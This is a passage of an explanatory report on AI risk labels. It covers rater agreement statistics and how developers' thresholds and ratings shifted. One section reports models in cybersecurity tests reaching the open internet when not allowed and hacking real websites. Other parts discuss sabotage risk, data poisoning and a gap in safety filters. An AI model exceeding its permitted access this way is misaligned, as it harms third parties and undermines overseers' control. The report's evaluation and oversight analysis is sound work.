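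But this definition still leaves a gap between Emerging and Competent. A model that outperforms 40% of skilled adults is probably much better than an unskilled person, which seems too good for "somewhat better", but it falls short of the 50th percentile required for Competent. Most raters would probably choose Emerging because it is the highest level the model has clearly passed, but the wording leaves the correct rating unclear.

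Other sources use "emerging" differently. The OECD says the higher levels of its scales cover "emerging or unevaluated aspects" of abilities, which are still hard for AI, whereas "Emerging" is near the bottom of the AGI levels. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers described AI companies' move into military work as an "emerging" harm, apparently meaning a growing one. The Decoder's report on the AGI levels used "emergent" instead, a word AI researchers often use for abilities that appear unexpectedly as models get larger.

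Choosing another word doesn't necessarily help. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) calls its lowest level "Embryonic AGI", but defines it as usually matching or beating humans on specific benchmark tasks, which is a different test from comparing a model with an unskilled person. It also calls the second of its three levels "Superhuman AGI", while Morris and colleagues reserve "Superhuman" for the top of their scale.

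Instead of a status label, a tracker could report the level, the recent change and the amount of evidence separately. Heron's entry would be "30%, no change in two years, several studies", and Egret's would be "4%, up from zero in six months, one small study". These entries are barely longer than a label, and the two raters would agree on them.

### What developers let outsiders see

Even independent raters can rely on developers for their evidence. The Future of Life Institute says it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor safety work because companies control what they disclose. It can't verify individual companies' claims, so it assumes that official reports are truthful. It also doesn't grade how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

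The institute also surveys companies. Five of the nine answered in 2026, and all five scored higher overall than the four that didn't, although the lowest-scoring respondent, Z.AI, beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer. But not answering can also lower a grade directly, because reviewers have less evidence and because answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Readers can't tell from the overall grades how much each explanation contributes.

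Scores for safety frameworks have a similar weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives a framework credit for describing the company's red teams (people who attack a model to find its faults), including their time, resources and access. A company that describes a weak red team in detail could therefore earn more credit than one that has an excellent team but leaves those details out.

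Developers have good reason to keep some details of their thresholds secret, since publishing them might help an attacker, but without those details an outside rater can't check whether a company put a cut-off in the right place. For the previous edition of its scorecard, the Future of Life Institute compiled what each developer had published about its thresholds. Anthropic had a list of specific weapons-related abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, but shared it only with selected organisations. Meta withheld details of how an attacker could carry out its threat scenarios.

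More disclosure doesn't always make a threshold better. In 2025, xAI published two unusually clear numerical limits. Its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and should be dishonest less than half the time on the MASK test. But the institute noted that xAI hadn't tied these numbers to any specific threat scenario, so an outsider could check whether a model met the limits without learning whether its scores were dangerous.

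Trackers that rely on the same disclosures can also repeat the same mistake. Suppose Heron's developer reports that the model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks, when better tools would have raised the figure to 60%. One tracker includes the 20% in an index, an expert group uses it to choose a level, and a journalist cites both. All three sources depend on one poor test, even though they appear to confirm each other. Epoch AI has a similar problem because developers may publish only their most flattering results. It reduces this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, whose operators also publish unflattering scores.

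The most direct solution is to run independent tests, as Gray Swan does, but a tracker that tests new releases can't cover unreleased models. In August 2026, OpenAI's own announcement was most outsiders' only evidence that Astra might be Critical.

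## Whether independent raters agree

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic normally publish one rating of a model for each threshold. None of them appears to have published ratings from two groups that separately applied the same threshold to the same evidence. METR's disagreements with Anthropic come closest, but nobody set them up as two blind ratings of the same models. It is therefore unknown how often a second group would choose a different label.

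Researchers have measured agreement on similar tasks, including rating AI agents, chatbot replies and medical evidence. Readers unfamiliar with agreement statistics can easily misread the results.

### How 92% agreement can be poor agreement

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of cases that two raters label the same way. Suppose two raters separately assess 100 models against one threshold.

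| | Rater 2: "not reached" | Rater 2: "reached" |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: "not reached" | 90 | 4 |
| Rater 1: "reached" | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92 of the 100 models. But each of them says "not reached" 94 times, so they would agree on most models even if they handed out their labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, *e* is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or about 0.887. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29.

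Kappa is this low because "reached" is rare. If a second pair of raters also disagreed on eight models, but both said "reached" for 46 and "not reached" for 46, their chance agreement would be only 0.5 and their kappa would be 0.84. The eight disagreements would have lowered their agreement by 8 of the 50 percentage points possible above chance, compared with 8 of only about 11 for the first pair.

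Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and Gwet's AC1 is one attempt to avoid it. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement:

AC1 = (*p* − *e*′) / (1 − *e*′), where *e*′ = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

Here *q*, the average share of models that the two raters label "reached", is 0.06. Chance agreement is then 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or about 0.113, and AC1 is about 0.91. Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) explain in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* that AC1 is based on the idea that raters guess only when they aren't sure how to classify a case. Gwet argues that chance agreement should therefore never exceed 0.5, whereas kappa's can approach 1.

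The same 100 models thus give a kappa of 0.29 and an AC1 of 0.91. The rate of agreement for each label is more useful to anyone who relies on that label. When one rater marks a model "reached", the other agrees in only two of six cases, compared with 90 of 94 for "not reached".

AC1 can also rise when a rater becomes careless. Suppose the second rater stops reading the evidence and labels all 100 models "not reached", while the first rater's labels stay the same. They now agree on 94 models, two more than before. Kappa and agreement on "reached" both fall to 0, but AC1 rises to 0.94.

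Wongpakaran and colleagues found something similar when pairs of clinicians diagnosed personality disorders. One pair agreed that seven of eight patients did not have avoidant personality disorder and disagreed about the eighth. Kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.86. The researchers, who include Kilem Gwet, the inventor of AC1, count such results in AC1's favour because it stays close to the raw agreement, which was 88% here. But the two clinicians never agreed that any patient had the disorder, and kappa reflects this while AC1 does not.

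No single statistic can establish whether raters are reliable, and every statistic is uncertain when the sample is small. Even with 100 models, a rough 95% interval for the kappa of 0.29 runs from just below zero to about 0.65, and no developer has rated close to 100 frontier models. Publishing the four counts in the table is better than publishing one statistic, because readers can then calculate whichever statistic they want.

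### Ordered scales and larger panels

Status ratings often have more than two levels, and it matters how far apart two raters are. Ordinary kappa counts all disagreements equally, while weighted kappa gives partial credit when the ratings are close. On a scale of below High, High and Critical, a common choice of weights counts a disagreement between below High and Critical twice as much as one between High and Critical.

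Like weighted kappa, Krippendorff's alpha can give more weight to disagreements between ratings that are further apart, and it equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It also works with any number of raters and with missing ratings.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the cases:

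ICC = *V*(cases) / (*V*(cases) + *V*(raters) + *V*(error))

*V* stands for variance. In this version of the ICC, a rater who is always stricter than the others lowers the result, even if everyone ranks the cases in the same order.

| Statistic | When it fits | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any labels | Can be high by chance |
| Cohen's kappa | The same two raters throughout, unordered labels | Low when one label is rare |
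| Weighted kappa | The same two raters throughout, ordered labels | Depends on the weights |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, most kinds of scale | Leaves out cases that only one rater rated |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Low when the cases are much alike |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more raters, unordered labels | Can stay high when raters never agree on the rare label |

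In a survey of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, Caban found that 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate common failures, so the proportion may be lower in the field as a whole.

Agreement statistics also have qualitative labels, and these vary by scale. A kappa of 0.29 is "fair" on one well-known scale and "poor" on another. Caban argues that the first scale, which came from behavioural science, has no special authority in AI evaluation. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, that scale is unsuitable for AC1 because AC1 and kappa values aren't comparable.

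### An outside rating of Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro includes what looks like a second opinion from outside specialists. They tested the model's radiological and nuclear abilities with their own methods and rated its potential for malicious misuse "moderate", on a scale of minimal, moderate, significant and catastrophic. Google DeepMind itself found that the model had not reached the weapons Critical Capability Level (CCL), and it called the outside rating consistent with its internal evaluations.

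This is weak evidence of agreement because the scales don't match. The CCL depends on how much additional harm would result from the model's help. The report lists the four steps of the outside scale but doesn't define them or specify which would have contradicted "not reached". If only "catastrophic" would have, a tester choosing labels at random would have agreed with the company three times out of four. If "significant" would have too, the random tester would still have agreed half the time.

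"Moderate" might also have been consistent with the opposite finding, that the model had reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL). Google DeepMind could have supported that finding by pointing out that the testers had found more than minimal potential for misuse.

The two ratings were not independent either. Google DeepMind used the outside testers' findings when it decided whether the model had reached the Critical Capability Level, and it judged whether those findings were consistent with its own. The outside testers also worked on an earlier version of the model, though Google DeepMind found no material difference in capability between that version and the final one.

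The written findings are better evidence than the label. In the outside tests, the model's answers weren't actionable or complete enough to provide significant uplift, which is close to what the CCL is about. Google DeepMind's own red team also found little uplift, but for a partly different reason. It considered the nuclear answers generally accurate and actionable, but no more novel than what was already on the web. The outside finding also covers radiological answers, which may explain some of the difference. If the next model gave more complete answers but nothing new, it would overcome the weakness found in the outside tests but not the one the red team found, and the two groups might then disagree.

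Google DeepMind could learn more by also asking the testers whether the model has reached the CCL. If they answered for several models, each time before seeing the company's conclusion, the results would fit into a two-by-two table like the one above.

### Agreement about principles

Experts do agree on a good deal about thresholds in general. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024. The experts responded to 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

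The most popular statement, with an average of 1.56, was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds averaged 1.54. The least popular statement, with an average of −1.43, was that AI companies alone should set thresholds.

But the average of 1.56 measures only how much the experts support a principle. They didn't rate any models, so the survey doesn't show whether they would agree on a label. Two of them could both strongly support outside verification and still disagree about whether Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, is High.

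About 32% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers, a change that could make labels more consistent. This was the highest share of neutral answers for any statement. Respondents in the private sector were less supportive than others of telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33).

### AI judges and the evidence they see

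In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) report some of the most detailed measurements of agreement in AI rating. They rated 30 publicly available AI agents, programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks. Each agent could earn 0 to 7 "stripes" for how well its developers had built it to be safe and reliable.

For each agent, software compiled a file of up to 90,000 characters of code and documentation. Three Claude models then scored 40 features from 0 to 3, such as whether something stops the agent from running forever. They could decline to score a feature if the file didn't contain enough information. Fixed rules converted the scores into a level.

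The researchers then compared the results from different panels of judges.

| | New panel, same evidence file | New panel and, for most agents, a new evidence file |
|---|---|---|
| Agents compared | 30 | 22 |
| Feature ratings that differed | 164 of 1,188 (14%) | 219 of 871 (25%) |
| Alpha for scores on the ordered 0–3 scale | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Agents with the same level | 27 of 30 | 11 of 22 |
| Kappa for levels | 0.79 | 0.09 |

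An alpha of 0.81 meets even Caban's standard for scoring that determines whether a model can be deployed. But the panels gave the same level to only half the agents, which is no better than chance.

Missing scores explain much of this. In 116 of the 219 ratings that differed, one panel gave a score and the other declined to. Alpha leaves these cases out, but they can still change an agent's level, because a missing score on an essential feature can leave the level undecided. When Naik and colleagues counted "not scored" as its own label, alpha fell to 0.63.

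A few essential features also have a large effect on the level. Nine of the one-stripe agents missed a higher level because of a single low safety score. Two panels can therefore agree on nearly every feature and still reach different levels.

Safety ratings also depended on what the evidence file contained. For nine agents, the researchers moved files whose names suggested safety controls to the front of the evidence file, so that the software was less likely to cut them. This changed 23 of 54 safety ratings but none of the agents' levels. By comparison, 6 of 54 ratings changed when a new panel saw the same evidence file without the reordering.

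OpenAI's process has a similar weakness, because staff compile the Capabilities Report before the Safety Advisory Group makes its recommendation. If a second group read the same report and chose the same label, that would be good evidence that the first group had read it sensibly, but not that another team of testers would have written a similar report.

AgentStripes is quite different from a threshold decision in other ways. It rates the quality of an agent's engineering, not the agent's ability to cause harm, and its fixed rules leave less room for judgment than a committee has. It also had no human raters. Its judges were all models from one family, which may share blind spots, and Naik and colleagues accept that the judges' agreement overstates how independent they were.

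AI judges don't necessarily agree with people, either. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* compared ChatGPT-o3's ratings of bias risk in medical trials with those of a panel of reviewers, and found a median weighted kappa of only 0.33.

### Psychiatrists with different standards

Human experts can disagree far more than the AgentStripes judges did. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then separately rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health problems. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy and the severity of potential harm.

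The single-rater intraclass correlation (ICC) was between 0.09 and 0.30 for every quality, below the 0.40 that researchers often treat as the minimum. Across all the scores it was 0.27, so only about 27% of the variation came from differences between the replies.

Averaging several raters improves reliability. If *r* is the ICC for one rater, the ICC for the average of *k* raters is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

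For three psychiatrists, this gives 0.53, which matches the study's own figure. Reaching 0.80 would take about 11 psychiatrists. It would take about 42 for the quality with the lowest agreement, which was how clearly a reply set out the limits of what an AI can do.

But the psychiatrists' disagreements were systematic. One of them gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on that quality. Another gave 170 replies a 4, and the first psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2.

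Interviews showed that the psychiatrists disagreed because they used different standards. The strict one gave a high score only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. An average of 3 doesn't correspond to either standard, and including more psychiatrists wouldn't change that.

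Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement can't resolve such disagreements, because they come from different but reasonable views of good care. That seems too pessimistic here. The scoring guide could have specified whether a reply must identify itself as coming from an AI, and both psychiatrists could have applied that rule even if one of them disagreed with it. They might still have argued about the rule, but their scores would have meant the same thing. The researchers accept that longer training might have made the scores more consistent, though they doubt it would have removed the underlying disagreement.

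The psychiatrists also disagreed more about some of the most dangerous situations. Their scores differed from their average by about 0.60 points for replies that risked encouraging suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, compared with 0.46 for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). This modest difference is worrying because a wrong rating could do the most harm in these dangerous cases.

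Threshold raters also have to apply vague terms, such as "meaningful" help, and may have different standards in mind. However, they rate a whole model using many kinds of evidence, and they can discuss it before deciding. Some of that evidence is easy to check, such as whether an attack on a browser works. The psychiatrists couldn't find out what a reply would have done to a real patient, so their task was more like deciding whether a model's biology advice would help a novice than whether Astra could break into a browser. The study had only three psychiatrists, so it shows that experts can disagree this badly, but not how often they do.

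### What written criteria can do

Medical researchers have been measuring agreement on labels for longer. Many medical reviewers use a system called GRADE to rate confidence in a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials generally starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as bias, conflicting results or imprecise estimates, and can raise it for strengths such as a very large effect.

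In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (2013), Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues tested whether these criteria help raters agree. They asked 10 students of health research and 15 members of the group behind GRADE to rate the evidence on 16 medical outcomes, first by overall impression and then with the criteria.

| | Students | GRADE group members |
|---|---|---|
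| Reliability by overall impression | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Reliability with the criteria | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The experts agreed with one another no better than the students did when both groups rated by impression alone. Using the criteria more than doubled reliability in both groups. Some of the gain could have come from looking at the same evidence a second time. The participants had also done two training exercises beforehand, so ordinary users might do worse.

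Reliability also rose with more raters, to 0.84 for four students and 0.79 for four group members. It didn't improve when Mustafa and colleagues paired people at random and asked them to agree on a rating. This is a reason for caution about ratings that a committee settles by discussion, as AI developers and Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) author teams do. Discussion may still correct a factual mistake, and it produces one label to act on, but collecting separate ratings first would show how much the members disagreed.

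Raters have agreed less when using GRADE in everyday work. Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, had pairs of experienced reviewers apply it to three reviews. Kappa for the overall rating was 0.44 in a review of treatments for bronchiolitis, a lung infection, and 0.18 in one on pain after hip fractures. In the third, on shoulder injuries, the reviewers agreed 58% of the time, but kappa was impossible to calculate because one of them gave every item the same rating.

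More recent figures vary too. *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* reports that one reviewer's GRADE ratings had a kappa of 0.5 with one colleague, 0.75 with a second and 1.00 with a third. All three pairs used the same written criteria, so the criteria don't guarantee agreement.

The reviewers in the study by Hartling and colleagues agreed most on whether studies had consistent results, with a kappa of 0.84 for bronchiolitis and 0.79 for hip fractures, but only 0.37 for shoulder injuries. They had a numerical guide for this judgment when a review combined its studies statistically. Results generally counted as consistent if a standard measure of variation between studies was below 20%, and inconsistent if it was above 50%. The reviewers disagreed more often when no such figure was available.

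Reviewers agreed much less on precision, with kappas of about 0.2 in all three reviews. To judge whether an estimate is precise enough, a reviewer needs a threshold for how large an effect would change a doctor's decision. Hartling and colleagues found it critical to set this threshold before rating the evidence, but reviewers usually didn't, and some areas of medicine had no accepted threshold. AI developers also leave the threshold undefined when they ask raters whether a model's help is "significant".

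## Why labels change over time

A developer may change a label because it has built a different model, learned more about the old one, or rewritten its rules for assigning labels. Announcements often mix these reasons, and readers can't tell whether AI has become more dangerous unless they can separate them.

### Five reasons for a new label

| What changed | Example | Did the model change? | Label drift? |
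|---|---|---|---|
| The model | More training doubles the number of attacks Heron can carry out | Yes | No |
| The evidence | OpenAI's August tests left Astra's rating open, and later ones settled it | No | No |
| The criteria | A developer replaces "help" with "substantially help" | No | Yes |
| The raters | A stricter committee takes over | No | Yes |
| The comparison point | A developer compares Heron with today's tools instead of those of 2021 | No | Yes |

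A change based on new evidence should make the label more accurate, so it doesn't count as drift. The last three reasons can change a label even when no one has learned anything new about the model.

A change of raters is the hardest of these causes to detect from outside. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, so next year's group may interpret "meaningful" differently from this year's. Anthropic and METR reached different conclusions about the same models. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, which left its models below the company's threshold for automated research. METR read the private version of Anthropic's report and much other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from those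 models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If METR took over the rating, the label could change even though the models had not.

A label can fall without anyone making a decision if the comparison point changes. Suppose a novice completes 40% of the steps in a laboratory task with Heron's help and 10% with the tools of 2021, a fourfold uplift. If the novice could complete 32% with today's free models, Heron's uplift over those is only 1.25 times. A developer that compares its models with everything currently available would see Heron's uplift shrink each time somebody released a better free model.

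The change may be justified. If novices can get most of the same help elsewhere, withdrawing Heron would prevent less harm. But the label now describes how much Heron adds to the help available elsewhere rather than what Heron can do, so people who read it as a capability rating will think the model got weaker.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) reported that the model had met the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company said it needed more study to decide whether Deep Think had also reached the Critical Capability Level. That November, it released Gemini 3 Pro, which did not meet the alert threshold. A reader who followed only the labels would conclude that Google's newer model knew less about weapons.

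The test results don't suggest that Gemini 3 Pro was less capable than Deep Think. Gemini 3 Pro scored significantly higher than earlier models on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, and made a notable gain over Deep Think on the part about planning DNA cloning. Google DeepMind found no statistically significant change on a test of fixing problems in virology experiments. These tests are multiple-choice, so they show only that a model has some of the knowledge an attacker would need. But Deep Think's alert was also based on the model having "enough technical knowledge" in some scenarios.

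Google DeepMind had changed the criteria in September, when it published version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework. The old CCL described a model that could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" with scientific protocols and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. The new one describes a model that helps attackers with low to medium resources in a set of reference scenarios, "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale".

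The new wording is broader in one way, since it includes better-equipped attackers. It is also more demanding, because raters now have to judge how much extra harm would follow in the real world, rather than whether the model made an attacker more capable.

In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain that Google DeepMind "sharpened" its Critical Capability Level (CCL) definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. The company later described the updated framework as better calibrated to real-world harm, which is a reasonable basis for changing the definitions. The Deep Think model card had already pointed out that carrying out an attack takes restricted materials and specialist skills, which a model's answers don't supply.

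Google DeepMind also had new evidence. For Gemini 3 Pro, experts tried to extract dangerous help at each stage of an attack and compared the answers with what the internet alone offered. The company also considered early results from a randomised trial in which Panoplia Laboratories had novices do physical laboratory work, some with AI models and some with only the internet. That trial included Gemini 2.5 Pro rather than Gemini 3 Pro. The published label therefore reflects a model, criteria and evidence that all changed within three months.

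The company at first could not rule out that the older model, Deep Think, had reached the CCL, but further analysis of the same model satisfied it that Deep Think had not. That analysis doesn't establish whether Deep Think would still set off the alert under version 3, which readers would need to know to compare the two labels.

The cybersecurity alert stayed on through the same rewrite. Google DeepMind also kept its precautions against weapons misuse for Gemini 3 Pro, so the missing alert didn't lead to weaker protection, at least for that model.

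### Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's ratings of the risk from misaligned models appear to have stayed level for almost a year and then risen by one step.

| Published | What Anthropic rated | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe | Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
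| February 2026 | Sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Misuse of a model's access that makes "significantly harmful outcomes" more likely | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

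The first rating comes from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which the company wrote as practice for later requirements. Anthropic later changed its description of the outcomes it was rating, from "catastrophic" in February to "significantly harmful" in April. Many more outcomes are significantly harmful than catastrophic, so "very low" was a stronger claim in April than in February, if the company chose those words with care.

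A label can also stay the same when the developer thinks the risk has risen. In April, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview riskier than its predecessors but still rated the risk "very low". Anthropic hadn't published an upper limit for that rating, so readers couldn't tell how close the new model was to exceeding it.

Neither edition's explanation of its terms does much to clarify these words. The executive summary of the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses "very low", "very low but not negligible" and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" without attaching a probability to any of them. It rates three of its four threats as some form of "very low", then immediately describes the risks as "low" for all four. This is consistent if "low" includes "very low", as it does in ordinary English, but contradictory if the two are separate steps on a scale.

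The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section defining what makes misalignment coherent, pervasive, known or severe. Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the definitions one by one in *Anthropic Risk Report*, but those he discusses don't include definitions of "low" or "very low".

Anthropic can be more exact. A footnote in February's report explains that a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a catastrophe means, for example, that it is at least 50% higher than it would otherwise have been. This gives readers some idea of how bad successful sabotage would be, but not of how likely Anthropic thinks sabotage is.

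On 25 June 2026, Anthropic corrected the system card for Mythos 5 and its companion model Fable 5. The executive summary had called the alignment risk "low", while a later section gave the intended rating of "very low". Seven weeks later, the company deliberately changed the rating to "low". Anyone relying on the uncorrected executive summary would have seen the same rating before and after that change.

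Anthropic attributed the August change to a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Mowshowitz describes one case in which models had open internet access 141,006 times in a test that wasn't supposed to allow it, and hacked real websites in three of those. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after similar problems at OpenAI.

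The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", and The Next Web concluded that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty and not new evidence. But the incidents were evidence, and uncertainty about an argument can itself raise the risk. Suppose Anthropic thinks the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% if its argument is sound and 5% if it isn't. If it is 90% sure of the argument, the overall risk is

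0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

If the incidents reduce its confidence to 80%, the overall risk becomes

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.08%

The risk has nearly doubled, although the argument is still probably sound. If the boundary between labels is 1%, the label should change. On this reading, the change to "low" was an ordinary response to new evidence, and Anthropic could have explained it by publishing its confidence in the argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) accepted "low" as their best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

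Mowshowitz also agrees with "low", and points to a simpler reason for it. Anthropic's argument includes the claim that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as someone poisoning a model's training data, is low. If that claim meant "low" rather than "very low", the overall rating had to be at least "low" whatever happened in the cybersecurity tests, because the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts.

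Who did the rating may also have affected the label. Anthropic gave one of its own models access to internal messages and had it review the report. The review described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested", with senior people on both sides. A slightly different group might have kept the rating at "very low", and all four published ratings would then have been the same.

### A correction to February's biology rating

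The August report also changed a rating that Anthropic had already published. In February, the company rated the risk of its models helping someone make known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It now says the rating should have been "low".

The reason was a gap in Anthropic's safeguards. The company uses filters to stop its models helping with biological weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters didn't run on the platforms where contractors chat with models and rate the replies. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, so nobody was reviewing what the contractors asked. The February report hadn't considered these platforms.

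Anthropic then had a model search every message people had sent in that period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people attack a model on purpose. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen conversations from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

A risk rating covers what could have happened as well as what did, so the gap was a reason to change the rating even though Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world danger. Anthropic believes that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. Finding this gap also made the company think it more likely that there were others.

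This change is the easiest in this section to classify. The models and the period were the same, but Anthropic learned something about its safeguards that it should have known in February. It also corrected the old label instead of only issuing a new one. A chart of the published ratings would exaggerate any later rise because it would start at "very low" rather than the corrected "low".

### Rewritten rules

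These labels came from frameworks that the developers were rewriting at the same time.

| Date | Developer | Change | Effect on comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Drops "Low" and "Medium" | Models below High no longer have a label |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Rewords its CCLs (version 3) | Weapons ratings before and after may differ for the same model |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Replaces its AI research thresholds (version 3.0) | Ratings against the old entry-level threshold stop |
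| April 2026 | Anthropic | Clarifies the new AI research threshold (version 3.1) | Rules out an easier reading |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Adds tracked levels below some CCLs (version 3.1) | Some models get a label that didn't exist before |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Rewords its threshold for new weapons (version 3.3) | Significant help is no longer enough |

OpenAI's change shows that a label can disappear even when nothing is wrong. Low and Medium had triggered no action, and the new framework treats both as "not High". But a rise from Low to Medium would have been a useful warning for anyone keeping records.

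Anthropic's AI research thresholds changed more substantially. Until February 2026 the company had two: the ability to fully automate entry-level research, and the higher threshold of dramatically speeding up progress. Version 3.0 kept something close to the higher one. A model reached the new threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Version 3.0 dropped the lower threshold, which Anthropic had found very hard to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6 two weeks earlier.

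This change is reasonable to defend because version 3.0 has a separate threshold for sabotage, the main worry behind the entry-level threshold. The sabotage threshold requires only a "moderate capacity" for acting independently and evading notice. But the ratings stopped showing whether a model could do a junior researcher's job, which was the original question, just as the answer was becoming interesting.

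Version 3.1 followed in April because readers couldn't tell whether the new wording referred to AI capabilities improving twice as fast or to researchers becoming twice as productive. Anthropic clarified that it meant the former and didn't regard this as a significant change, though anyone who had assumed the latter would disagree. Suppose progress depends equally on researchers' productivity and on computing power, so that doubling productivity alone speeds up progress by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. A model that doubled every researcher's output would then have met the productivity threshold but fallen well short of the one Anthropic intended.

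By July the baseline had also changed, from progress in 2018–2024 to the fastest extended rate before AI contributed much to the work. This can make the threshold harder to reach, because the fastest stretch of a period is at least as fast as its average. For example, if effective computing power grew sixfold a year on average but ninefold a year in the fastest stretch, doubling the rate of progress would mean 36-fold annual growth using the average as the baseline and 81-fold using the fastest stretch.

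Google DeepMind can move an alert threshold without issuing a new version of its framework. Suppose the alert on some test is set at 60 points, and experts think the critical capability level (CCL) corresponds to about 90. A model scores 65, the experts decide it is still well below the CCL, and the company moves the alert to 75. The next model scores 70 and doesn't trigger the alert. The records show an alert for the first model and none for the second, although the second scored higher.

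An alert that goes off too early for every new model soon stops being useful, so it makes sense to adjust the threshold to trigger it later. Google DeepMind can also adjust thresholds to trigger alerts earlier if models are improving so fast that the safety margin has become too thin. Publishing each change with its date and reason would let outsiders see whether alerts are moved earlier or later more often.

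Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. He thinks loosening a rule should require much stronger justification than it does now, especially when a model is about to trigger that rule. He would still allow it, because companies that could never relax a rule would never write a strict one. He also expects developers to act when a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't technically crossed a threshold, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good decisions so far about what to release.

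The timing gives his suspicion some support. Google DeepMind reworded its weapons CCL seven weeks after Deep Think set off the alert. Anthropic replaced its entry-level research threshold two weeks after struggling to show that a model hadn't reached it. Anthropic also reworded its threshold for new weapons in May 2026, and by August it reported that its models might give significant help to the attackers in question but didn't meet the new definition. In all three cases, the later models fell below the revised threshold.

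But developers also learn most about a threshold when a model gets close to it. A vague phrase does no harm until somebody has to apply it. In 2025 Anthropic committed to reconsidering its thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of required safeguards, which is roughly when a model reaches a threshold. The timing of a rule change alone therefore can't show whether a developer learned something or loosened the rule for convenience. Not every change has loosened the rules, either. Google DeepMind added its tracked levels to catch less extreme risks sooner.

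### How the Red List records changes

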